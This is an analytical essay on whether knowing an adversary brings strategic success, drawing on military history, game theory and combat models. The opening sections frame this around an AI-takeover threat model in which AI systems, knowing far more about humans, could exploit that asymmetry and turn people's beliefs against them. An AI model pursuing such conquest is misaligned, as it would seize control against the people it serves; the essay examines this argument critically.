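# Does Understanding an Adversary Better Lead to Strategic Success?

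## What it means to know an adversary, and what counts as success

Military thinkers have asked since ancient times whether knowing an enemy well helps to defeat it. Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist, attributed the victories of wise generals to foreknowledge. In *Intelligence in war*, the British military historian John Keegan examined campaigns from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet to the Second World War and concluded that good intelligence is not enough for success and that willpower matters more. The question has since come up in debates about AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

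### The argument

Some writers on AI risk look to the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century for a precedent. A few hundred Europeans landed among peoples they had barely heard of, and within a few years they ruled them. An AI system that has learned from much of what humanity has written would start with far more to go on. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Conquerors such as Hernán Cortés in Mexico knew little about the peoples they attacked, and won anyway.
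2. AI systems know a great deal about humans.
3. The more an attacker knows about its target, the likelier it is to win.
4. So comparisons with the conquests understate the danger from AI.

Few people claim in exactly these terms that understanding an adversary better leads to strategic success. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, the lawyer and ethicist Francisco Lobo puts humanity on the weaker side of an "epistemic asymmetry", a relationship in which one side knows far more than the other. Lobo thinks this leaves humans as exposed as the Aztecs or the Māori were on the eve of first contact, and that the data exposing them came from their own minds. The essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that AIs might use our religious and moral beliefs against us.

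Premise 1 is shaky because "knew little" can mean little in absolute terms or less than the other side. *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts made before reading the histories, gives a 90% chance of finding that Cortés had significantly more relevant data than the Aztec leaders, who had not heard what the Spanish did on Hispaniola. If that is right, Cortés knew little about Mexico but was still better informed than his opponents. In Lobo's account, too, the Europeans seem to have been better informed.

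Premise 2 also needs a limit, because a model can capture an enormous amount about people in general and still be only moderately good at predicting what a particular person or country will do. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models by giving them part of a person's record, such as questionnaire answers or online posts, and asking them to predict answers that had been held back. Across 29 domains of behaviour, general-purpose frontier models averaged between 39% and 42% accuracy, while Chiron, a model the team trained for this purpose, reached 50%. When the models simulated participants in social science experiments, the general models' estimates of effect sizes were off by at least 1.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 for Chiron. The paper also cites earlier work in which simulated populations only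 weakly reproduced the differences between countries. A general who is trying to be unpredictable is presumably even harder to predict than the people in these studies.

The remaining premise, premise 3, is that more knowledge makes victory more likely, and the argument depends mostly on it. Premise 1 is in tension with it. If Cortés won while knowing little, then either more knowledge would have made his victory more certain, or something else decided the outcome and more knowledge would have changed nothing. His victory is consistent with both. Premise 3 also uses "knows" and "win" loosely, and people who disagree about the premise often mean different things by these words.

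### Three kinds of knowledge

**Targeting knowledge** is knowing where an adversary's people, weapons and systems are and how to hit them. US forces had it in January 2026, when they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that a small CIA team had spent months in the country learning Maduro's movements and habits, while special forces practised on a replica of the house. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that the US also had stealth drones and a source who could get close to him. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said the Americans knew what Maduro ate, what he wore and what pets he kept.

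**Knowledge of intentions** is knowing what an adversary plans and how it will respond to one's actions. American and British intelligence services knew Russia's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022 in accurate detail. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, recounts that they also wrongly assumed Russia would take over swiftly. Knowing Moscow's plan did not enable them to predict how the war would go once Ukrainians fought back.

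**Sociocultural knowledge** is knowing how a society works, including its groups, loyalties, customs, interests and politics. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company faced a much larger army under the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Clive knew that the nawab's commander, Mir Jafar, wanted the throne, and had struck a bargain with him. A large part of the nawab's army stood aside, and the Company won.

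An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack the others. A team can track a leader to his home without knowing who will govern after him. The text that AI systems learn from presumably contains a lot of sociocultural knowledge but much less targeting knowledge, because governments keep much of the latter secret and it goes out of date when people move.

### Tactical and strategic success

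Tactical success is winning a single engagement or carrying out a single operation. The capture of Maduro was a tactical success, however Venezuela turns out. Strategic success is achieving the political or final aim for which a conflict was begun, and preserving that result. Clive's victory at Plassey led to strategic success. The East India Company wanted a compliant ruler and secure trade. Within a decade it held the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and British rule lasted until 1947.

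Much of the case for premise 3 concerns the tactical kind. Gregory Elder makes about the best version of that case in *Intelligence in War* (2006), written for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Elder argues that accurate, timely intelligence, rather than numbers or technology, decided five battles, from Bull Run in 1861 to the Israeli air strike that opened the Six-Day War in 1967. The battles are good examples of how knowledge can beat numbers in a single battle. But the Confederacy, which won at Bull Run, and Germany, which won at Tannenberg in 1914, both lost their wars.

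Keegan's side of the dispute has the same gap. In *Intelligence in War*, a review of Keegan's book in the same CIA journal, Michael Warner thought the sceptical thesis reasonable but not new, since the historian David Kahn had already called intelligence a "secondary factor in war". Warner complained that Keegan left out strategic intelligence altogether, which national leaders use to understand and influence foreign powers. So the best-known dispute over whether intelligence wins wars is largely about battles.

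Simon Mayall, a retired British general who was deputy commander of the coalition in Baghdad, deals with both levels. His Engelsberg Ideas essay, *The other side of the hill*, begins with a claim much like premise 3: commanders who based their decisions on information have had military success, and those who neglected it have often lost. Mayall then distinguishes tactical intelligence, for the fight at hand, from operational intelligence, for a whole campaign, and strategic intelligence, for deciding whether to go to war and how to end it. The German army in the Soviet Union had good operational intelligence, and so did the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003. Both campaigns ended in political failure, which Mayall blames on poor strategic intelligence and the lack of an achievable political aim. The 2026 war with Iran has since tested the same distinction.

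### Binding constraints

A bakery has ovens for 400 loaves a day and flour for 600, so more flour would not increase its output. Another oven that can bake 300 loaves would raise output to 600, and the bakery would then need more flour to go further. Economists call the factor in shortest supply the binding constraint, because only more of that factor would change the outcome.

In war, a side can win without knowing its adversary well in every respect. The Marine Corps Association's *On Intelligence Part I* asks how US forces defeated the world's fourth-largest armed force so one-sidedly in the Gulf War of 1991 when their tactical intelligence was "out to lunch". Mayall credits the coalition with good operational intelligence, so it did know something about its enemy. Still, if a Marine force can win that easily without an effective tactical intelligence apparatus, then a lack of tactical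 intelligence was not what limited it, and better tactical intelligence might have saved lives without changing who won.

The bakery model is too rigid in one respect, because knowledge can replace some soldiers even though flour cannot replace an oven. A commander who knows where the attack will come can leave other places thinly held. Elder calls intelligence a "force multiplier". Taken literally, this means that strength is force times knowledge, so more knowledge helps anyone who has any force at all. If strength instead depends on whichever of the two is scarcer, as in the bakery, more knowledge helps only until force is the scarcer. Real conflicts probably fall somewhere between these cases, and it takes evidence to tell where a given conflict falls.

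This matters for the step to premise 4. Knowledge must have been what the conquerors lacked, or what an AI system would otherwise lack, rather than just something that helps in general.

### Four conditions

For knowledge to become success, four things have to hold:

1. The knowledge answers the question that matters.
2. The people who decide act on it.
3. The means to use it exist.
4. The adversary does not adapt faster than the knowledge can be put to use.

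In Elder's account, Bull Run only just met all four conditions. In July 1861 the Union had nearly 36,000 men outside Washington. The Confederates had 21,000 at Manassas Junction under General Beauregard and another 12,800 near Harpers Ferry under General Johnston, and the government in Richmond would let them combine only if an attack was imminent. The Confederates therefore needed to know the date of the attack. On 10 July Rose Greenhow, who kept a salon in Washington and belonged to a Confederate spy ring, sent word that the Union army would advance on the 16th. President Davis still refused to move Johnston. On the 16th Greenhow sent a second message saying that the army was marching that day, and the order to Johnston went out that night. A railway provided the last of the means, bringing in Johnston's reinforcements on the evening before the battle. The Union commander also kept to the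 plan that Greenhow had betrayed. If Davis had refused a second time, or the trains had run a day late, the Confederates would probably have lost despite equally good spying.

Acting on the knowledge may be the condition whose failure is hardest to notice. In *Knowing the Adversary*, a study of how states read each other's intentions, Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders rely largely on their existing beliefs and personal impressions, while intelligence agencies watch for changes in military capabilities. Because they look at different evidence, a better report from the agency may not change a leader's mind. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that leaders often ignore their own experts after sizing up a rival face to face. European services likewise refused to believe the American and British warnings about Ukraine. Consistent with this, Elieson (2026), in *The Enduring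 Nature of Intelligence*, lists a close relationship between intelligence collectors and decision-makers as one of the lasting requirements of intelligence.

According to a 2025 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, a commander must fit together ends, ways and means to use intelligence properly. Whether an adversary's adaptation succeeds depends mostly on which side acts first. Japan changed its naval ciphers on 28 May 1942, a week before the Battle of Midway, but the Americans had already read the plan. A change three weeks earlier could have left them unsure of it.

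Keegan similarly lists five stages, in which someone must acquire, deliver, accept, interpret and implement the intelligence. Even if each stage succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Keegan's list leaves out the adversary, who may have changed plans by the time the fifth stage is complete.

### The circular defence

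Premise 3 predicts nothing if "understanding" an enemy just means winning. Whenever a side with excellent intelligence lost, anyone who believes that knowledge brings victory could reply that it did not *really* understand its enemy, and no defeat could count against that belief.

Even careful writers can come close to judging a side's intelligence by whether it won. Keegan describes how the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson used superior knowledge of the terrain to elude a much stronger Union force until the Union wore the Confederates down. He takes this as evidence that intelligence does not overcome superior force. A critical review from the Hoover Institution argues instead that Jackson won for as long as he had better intelligence and lost when he no longer had it. The reviewer may well be right, but the argument is circular unless we can tell when Jackson's advantage ended from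 evidence other than the defeat, such as the scouts' reports or the maps each side was using.

The remedy is to judge knowledge by what people recorded before the outcome. The CIA and MI6 expected Russia to invade Ukraine and win quickly. Both judgements predate the result, so we can mark the first right and the second wrong. Without those records, someone who remembered only one of the judgements could easily say afterwards that the agencies had understood Russia, or that they had not. The forecasts about Cortés serve the same purpose for a reader of history. They cannot show what anyone knew in 1519, but they make it harder for the writer to believe afterwards that the books said what he had expected all along.

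The four conditions need the same treatment, since otherwise a defender of the claim could explain away any defeat by saying that one of them had failed. Davis's refusal to move Johnston came before the battle, so it counts as a failure to act on knowledge regardless of the outcome. But commanders know things they never write down, and agencies word some forecasts loosely enough to fit several outcomes. If nobody recorded a clear judgement beforehand, the case is weak evidence for either side.

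## What information about an opponent is worth in theory

Historians can rarely establish exactly what a commander knew, but in a mathematical model we can specify what each side knows, change only that, and calculate how the result changes. These models leave out most of what makes war difficult, but we can use them to estimate when more knowledge should help and roughly how much.

### One decision-maker facing nature

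Suppose a commander can defend only one of two valleys against raiders. Seventy percent of raids come through the northern valley, regardless of what the commander does. Without further information, the commander should always defend the north, and will be right 70% of the time.

A scout who names the correct valley 90% of the time raises this to 90%, but one who is right only 60% of the time adds nothing. Out of 100 raids, the less accurate scout would report "south" wrongly 28 times and correctly 18 times, so the north is still more likely even after a report of "south". The commander does best to ignore this scout and stays at 70%.

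In work published in 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell proved the general result that better information never lowers the best expected payoff a lone decision-maker can achieve. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) explains that this is because anyone with the better information can imitate someone with the worse. With the 90% scout, for instance, the commander could reverse three in every eight reports at random, which would make them right only 60% of the time. The commander would have no reason to do this, but because the option exists, the better scout cannot leave the commander worse off.

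*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this "garbling" as one of three equivalent ways to define better information. Another is that every strategy available with the worse source is also available with the better one. The third is that every rational decision-maker, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, would be at least as happy with the better source.

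This definition is demanding, and in many pairs of sources neither is more informative than the other. An attacker who has read everything a people has written and an attacker with a spy in the enemy's headquarters each know things that the other does not. Neither one's information is a garbled version of the other's, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them. Premise 3, that an attacker who knows more is likelier to win, assumes that knowledge is a single quantity, which is often false.

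The theorem is also about the best achievable payoff, which people may not reach. A commander who always trusted the 60% scout would be right 60% of the time, which is worse than having no scout at all. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) makes the same point about decision rules in general, that more informative data can lead to worse decisions unless the rule picks the best action for every state of belief. More intelligence can presumably hurt leaders who overreact to every report in the same way.

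Accurate information can also make no difference. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a survey of military models from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Washburn writes that information has value only if a decision-maker is uncertain and has the power to act on what they learn. Washburn quotes an American general, Robert Scales, who worried that soldiers with more information on the battlefield might "just die smarter". One model in the survey plans air strikes and scores each plan by the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. The best plan scores 119.4 without a weather forecast and 139.7 with one. If the aircraft had to fly the same missions whatever the weather, the forecast would be worth nothing.

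### Matching pennies

Gathering information about an enemy differs from gathering information about the weather because the enemy can respond. Jean-Pierre Ponssard noted in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* that when one competitor gathers information, the others may change what they do.

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which this happens. Two players each lay down a coin showing heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

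Suppose the second player shows heads 70% of the time. A first player who notices this can always play heads and earn an average of 0.4 a round (0.7 − 0.3). If the second player tosses the coin instead, the first player will earn 0 on average even if they know this, because whatever they play will match half the time. Tossing the coin is the second player's equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a fixed average result against any opponent. The second player could therefore announce the strategy in advance without doing any worse. To gain an advantage, the first player would need to know how the coin had landed, and a spy who could report that would let them win every round.

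Exploiting an opponent also has a price, because a player who always plays heads has become predictable too. If the second player switches to tails, the first player loses 1 a round, and needs two and a half good rounds to make up for each bad one. The first player can compromise by playing heads more than half the time but not always:

| How often the first player plays heads | Average earnings if the opponent plays heads 70% of the time | Average earnings against the worst possible opponent |
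| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −1 |

How far a player should go in exploiting an opponent depends on how much the player trusts their opponent model, a prediction of how that opponent will act. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling worked out a general method, the restricted Nash response, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The player assumes that the opponent will behave as the model predicts with probability p and will otherwise be free to reply as well as possible. The player then computes an equilibrium strategy for this modified game. The result ranges from the ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to all-out exploitation at p = 1.

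In matching pennies the answer changes abruptly. Always playing heads earns 0.4p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. A player who is less confident than that should ignore the model and toss the coin. Larger games allow better compromises. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, the method produced strategies that still exploited a suspected habit but were much more robust than all-out exploitation. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* treats the case in which the model comes from past games. The player wants to profit from that record, but it may be inaccurate or incomplete, and the more the player relies on it, the more exposed they are.

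In a zero-sum game, true knowledge of the situation can't harm a player, even if the opponent finds out about it. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) explain in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff in such a game. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* reaches the same conclusion for games where each side has secrets from the other. Blackwell's imitation argument still works here because the player can keep using the old equilibrium strategy, which guarantees the old payoff however the opponent reacts. The exploiter who loses 1 a round had a belief about the opponent that was no longer true, so that example doesn't contradict the result.

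Washburn finds that extra information can hurt a player in these games only if the player is mistaken about which game they are playing, and the opponent knows this and sends misleading signals. Washburn thinks these circumstances are rather odd, but they seem less odd in war, where deceiving the enemy is normal.

### Using knowledge can give it away

A smuggler wants to cross a border by one of two mountain passes, only one of which is open this winter. The smuggler knows which one is open, but the border guard thinks each is equally likely. The guard can watch one pass each night. The smuggler earns 1 on any night they take the open pass while the guard is at the other. In the morning, tracks in the snow show the guard which pass the smuggler took, but not whether they got across.

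A smuggler who knew no more than the guard would choose the open pass half the time and find it unguarded half of those times, earning an average of 1/4 a night. On a single night, knowing which pass is open doubles this to 1/2. Over a long winter, though, a smuggler who always used the open pass would soon reveal which one it was, and the guard would watch it every night. A theorem by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, on which Lehrer and Rosenberg build, gives the best average that the informed smuggler can secure in the long run. Here it is 1/4, the same as without the information, and the smuggler can secure it only by picking a pass at random each night, as if they knew nothing.

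This example is extreme, and in other games an informed player can keep part of the advantage by revealing only a little. Still, this kind of knowledge is worth most in a single decisive move and least in a long contest where the opponent can watch what the informed player does. Opponents may also become more cautious when they might be found out. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies games in which one player can pay for information about what the other will do. In some cases the paying player responds by buying more information, and in others the opponent switches from riskier strategies to safer ones that limit the losses.

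### Chicken

In most conflicts both sides have something to lose, so their interests are only partly opposed. The usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
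| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose at the same time, and neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, the natural equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time. Against such an opponent, swerving and going straight both earn an average of 2.

Now suppose the first driver can see the other's move before choosing, and the second driver knows this. The second driver goes straight. The first driver can then get 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so they swerve. The better-informed driver's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the other driver gets 4.

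The first driver would like to ignore what they see, as Blackwell's decision-maker could, but can't convince the second driver that they will. The loss comes from the second driver knowing about the first one's foresight. If the second driver didn't know, they would still swerve half the time, and the first driver would earn 4 or 1 depending on what they saw, an average of 2.5. So seeing the other's move raises the first driver's payoff by 0.5 if they can keep this foresight secret, and lowers it by 1 if they can't.

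Thomas Schelling made this sort of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two parachutists have landed some way apart, and each would rather the other did the walking. One announces over the radio that their receiver is broken and that they will wait where they are, so the other has to walk.

Knowledge can be harmful even without a threat of disaster. Suppose two people guess whether a hidden card is red or black, the second after hearing the first. If they agree, each gets 2. If they disagree, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to disagree, and each can expect 3. If the second player knows that the first has seen the card, the first names the true colour, the second copies it, and each gets 2. Lehrer and Rosenberg credit the game theorist Abraham Neyman with observing more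 generally that a player might prefer not to receive information because the other players would know that the player had it.

An outsider can take advantage of this. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) analyse a "maven", who isn't playing but has information that matters to the players. They work out which outcomes the maven can bring about just by choosing what to tell the players. Lehrer and Rosenberg cite the paper for the finding that players would sometimes do better to discard relevant information.

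These results probably apply to some conflicts much more than others. Knowledge hurts its holder as it does in Chicken only if the opponent knows about it and can commit first, and both sides fear the same disaster. A nuclear crisis is a good example. An attacker who intends to take everything shares few interests with the victim, so a war of conquest is closer to a zero-sum game, in which accurate information doesn't hurt its holder.

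### Knowledge and numbers

In all of these games a player who knows the best move can simply make it. In a war it also takes soldiers and weapons. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with a pair of equations. Suppose that side A has A soldiers, each of whom puts α enemies out of action per hour, and that side B has B soldiers with effectiveness β. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

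Each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how effective they are. Let A and B be the number of soldiers on each side, and α and β their effectiveness. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating, we find that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side that starts with the larger value of effectiveness times number squared therefore wins, which is why military analysts call this the square law.

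If knowledge of an opponent makes a side more effective, for instance because its soldiers waste fewer shots, doubling its effectiveness offsets an enemy force only about 1.41 (√2) times as large as its own. To offset a force three times as large, it must be nine times as effective. If 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side wins with 172 losses. If the 1,000 become twice as effective, the larger side still wins, with 354 losses.

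Elder called intelligence a "force multiplier". Under the square law, it is worth much more if it changes how many soldiers fight at once than if it makes each soldier more effective. An army of 3,000 split into three equal detachments has a strength of 3 × 1,000², a third of what it would have together. A force of about 1,732 equally effective soldiers that knew where the detachments were, and could catch them one at a time, would fight the whole army to a draw. At Bull Run, intelligence instead helped a divided side unite, as Greenhow's messages let the two Confederate forces join up in time. By the square law this nearly doubled their strength, although the real battle was far messier than the model.

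The square law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy, survivors switch to new targets at once, effectiveness never changes, and nobody retreats or sends reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies it only to direct fire. For ancient hand-to-hand fighting and for indirect fire, it uses linear laws, under which a force's strength is its effectiveness times its number of soldiers. A side outnumbered 3 to 1 then needs to be only three times as effective as its enemy to match it.

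The theory's best argument for the value of targeting knowledge is probably that knowing where the enemy is can change which law of combat applies. In S. J. Deitchman's 1962 model of guerrilla warfare, the guerrillas can see and aim at the soldiers, while the soldiers fire blindly into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. If blind fire is at first 50 times less effective than aimed fire, the soldiers must outnumber the guerrillas by 10 to 1 to win (√(2 × 50) = 10). If the soldiers could find the guerrillas and aim equally well, any majority would be enough.

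Washburn, however, gives an example in which spending more on information leaves a force worse off. Two forces of 100 units each fight, and Blue has to identify Red's units before it can kill them. With good firepower and moderate surveillance, Blue has 61.63 units left on day 4. If it instead spends more on surveillance and less on firepower, it has 50.51 left. Even the original surveillance system identifies Red's units almost instantly, so firepower is the binding constraint. Washburn points out that one could easily choose numbers that reverse the result.

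The evidence that the square law fits real battles is mixed. For the Battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.9937, where 1 is a perfect fit). But a linear law reached 0.9027 and a logarithmic one 0.9414, so the battle is only modest evidence for the square law over the others. The basic laws did not fit the Battle of Kursk in 1943, even when it was divided into phases. *Lanchester combat models* also casts doubt on how closely the equations fit past battles, but adds that teachers of tactics value them for prompting careful thought about the conditions of a fight. It seems safest to use the law as a rough guide to how hard it is to make up for being outnumbered, and not to take the ninefold figure literally.

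### Wars between rivals who understand each other

Knowledge might also bring success without a battle. If two rivals could both foresee how a war would end, they could agree on those terms now and avoid the cost of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states so often fail to do this. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (0.5 × 100 − 20), and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

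If each side is certain that it would win, however, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. Sharing information could bring their estimates closer, but the side with better information may have good reason to keep it secret. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan's far superior intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and Japan also knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. Japan's knowledge helped it win the war that followed, but being unable to share that knowledge had made the war harder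 to avoid.

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. This can cause a war even when "states understand each other's motivations perfectly".

In a longer version of the example, the two states share $100 a year for ten years. A war still costs each side $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state has an 80% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year. Attacking now is worth $780 to it (0.8 × 1,000 − 20). If it waits, its rival will offer it only what it could then expect from fighting, which is $160 (0.2 × 900 − 20). The declining state therefore attacks, because waiting would leave it with $260 even if its rival handed over the full $100 this year.

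Both states would have been better off with fixed shares of $80 and $20 a year. Over ten years these come to $800 and $200, compared with $780 and $180 from war. But the rising state cannot commit to paying $80 once it is stronger, and both know it. Neither has any secrets, so better intelligence would not help. They need someone to enforce the agreement, or a way for the rising state to give up some of its new strength.

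Fearon suggests that this partly explains the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power made them readier to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends this reasoning to states racing to develop superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

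Fearon's theory is about why wars begin, not who wins them. But strategic success includes keeping what one has won, and a commitment problem like the one in his theory presumably arises when the fighting stops. A conqueror may understand exactly what the defeated side wants and still be unable to convince it that the terms won't get harsher once it disarms.

### What the theory predicts

In theory, then, premise 3 is true only in a weak form. Having accurate information cannot lower the best result that a lone decision-maker or a player in a zero-sum contest can secure, but it raises that result only in some situations.

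Knowledge of an opponent should decide the outcome when the opponent has a plan or habit that it will not change in time, when the two sides are close enough in strength for a better choice to change the result, and when a single move can settle the contest. These conditions are more common in battles than in whole wars, so we should expect more tactical successes than strategic ones to have depended on such knowledge.

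Knowledge about an opponent should be worthless to someone who would act the same way without it, or whose opponent is already playing an equilibrium strategy. It also should not make a rival any more able to keep its promises. It should hurt its holder if the opponent knows about it and can commit first, or if the holder relies too heavily on a poor report or an outdated model of the opponent.

The value of understanding an opponent also depends on relative strength. An attacker with overwhelmingly greater resources will usually win whether or not it understands its victim, and one with almost no resources will usually lose however much it knows. Cases between these extremes provide the best evidence about premise 3.

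## Historians' cases: the conquest of Mexico and the codebreakers of the Second World War

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, dominated central Mexico from Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 250,000 people. By August 1521 the Spaniards and their allies had taken the city. Scholars have disagreed for centuries about how much of the victory came from understanding the enemy.

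### Todorov's explanation

In the sixteenth century, the French essayist Montaigne argued that the Spaniards would have had no chance without their metal, guns and tricks, and without the shock that horses and bearded strangers caused people who had never seen them. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu thought weapons mattered less, since the Greeks and Romans had also relied on bows. He blamed despotism and superstition, and imagined that a Descartes teaching in Mexico a hundred years before Cortés would have saved the empire.

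In *The Morality of Conquest* (1984), the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov compares Montaigne's approach with Montesquieu's and prefers the latter. He argues against Montaigne that we can't remove a society's weapons or habits of mind one at a time and leave the rest as it was. If he is right, it is hard to say how much any single advantage, including knowledge, contributed.

In *The Conquest of America*, first published in French in 1982, Todorov argues that Cortés won because he understood the Mexica better than they understood him. Todorov distinguishes communication between people from communication between people and the world. The Mexica were experts in the second, which included omens, the calendar and ritual precedent. When strangers arrived who fitted no precedent, the Mexica asked "How are we to know?", while the Spaniards asked "What are we to do?" Cortés looked for interpreters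 and information before gold, and he took care over what the Mexica would believe about him.

Cortés learned that local people called the Spaniards *teotl*, a word that could mean a god, a capricious spirit or someone impersonating one. So he sent Heredia, an old musketeer with a scarred face, one blind eye and a limp, to go through the forest with some local allies, firing into the air. Cortés wanted everyone to hear that a *teotl* was coming to kill the Mexica.

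Todorov thinks the Spaniards had advantages besides reading people. The 1984 essay calls both their faster psychological adaptation and their superior technology "incontestable". Todorov also claimed to have written the book as a moralist, according to Castany Prado's *Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (2021), so it is not quite a history.

### How Cortés learned, and what he did with it

Cortés's first good source was Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had been shipwrecked in 1511 and had lived among the Maya of Yucatán until he joined the expedition in 1519. Aguilar spoke Maya but not Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Soon afterwards the people of Tabasco gave the Spaniards twenty enslaved women, one of whom, Malinche, spoke both languages. Aguilar translated Cortés's Spanish into Maya, and Malinche translated the Maya into Nahuatl. Reinhard (2020), in *Agency, Cooperation, and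 Oligarchy*, describes Malinche as Cortés's adviser as well as his interpreter, and as a key figure in the conquest.

According to *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003), Cortés soon learned from his translators that the Mexica had the most powerful army in the region, that they made other cities choose between paying tribute and fighting, and that his best strategy was to turn those cities against them. With this sociocultural knowledge, Cortés and his 500 men could see where they might find an army. He knew little about Mexico, and none of this, when he left Cuba, but he knew much more by the time he marched inland that summer.

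The Spaniards' most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Mexica. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards before joining them. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 as Moctezuma's guest, accompanied by many hundreds of Tlaxcalans. The following spring, a rival Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed on the coast to arrest Cortés. He went to meet it and won over its men, but while he was away the garrison he had left in Tenochtitlan provoked an uprising. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out, killing between 400 and 600 of them and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans.

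The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose people could probably have finished them off but took them in instead. Cortés rebuilt his forces there, and by April 1521 he had about 900 Spaniards. Thousands of indigenous soldiers fought beside them in the siege that followed. Reinhard thinks that without such troops Cortés might have conquered a city or two, but no more.

### What Todorov's critics say

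It isn't clear whether Cortés was using his Tlaxcalan allies or they were using him. Matthew Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), as the historian Cañizares-Esguerra summarises it in a review, argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital, including a detour to the city of Cholula, where the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred the local lords. Cortés claimed that he had forestalled a plot, but in Restall's account the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre because Cholula had recently deserted their alliance for the Mexica. Restall also describes the final siege as a war among Nahua (Nahuatl-speaking) factions that the Spanish captains did not control. The American Historical Association's *An Overview* adds that Cortés's allies frequently deceived him. If Restall is even partly right, the Tlaxcalans understood Cortés at least as well as he understood them.

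Townsend puts more weight on steel, horses and ships. On open ground a few horsemen could turn a fight, and metal armour stopped most arrows. In Townsend's view this superiority also held the alliance together. Tlaxcala made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of its villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses. During the siege, many allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards. In Cortés's own account, the allies returned straight after a ship had brought him powder and crossbows, although the usual story is that they returned once a Mexica prophecy of victory within eight days had failed. On this reading, knowing about the divisions among the peoples of Mexico would have been of little use to Cortés if he couldn't protect his friends or punish his enemies.

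Reinhard gives less weight to the weapons and thinks their advantage faded as each side learned from the other. In his view, the coalition depended on both military success and Cortés's skilful diplomacy, which is partly consistent with Todorov's thesis.

Smallpox also struck at a bad time for the Mexica. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick date the epidemic in Tenochtitlan to the last four months of 1520, between the Spaniards' expulsion and their return. It killed Moctezuma's successor. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war, because it also weakened the Spaniards' allies. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, considers disease and local loyalties central to the explanation. Even if the epidemic hit both sides equally, it could still have favoured the Spaniards, who were getting reinforcements by sea.

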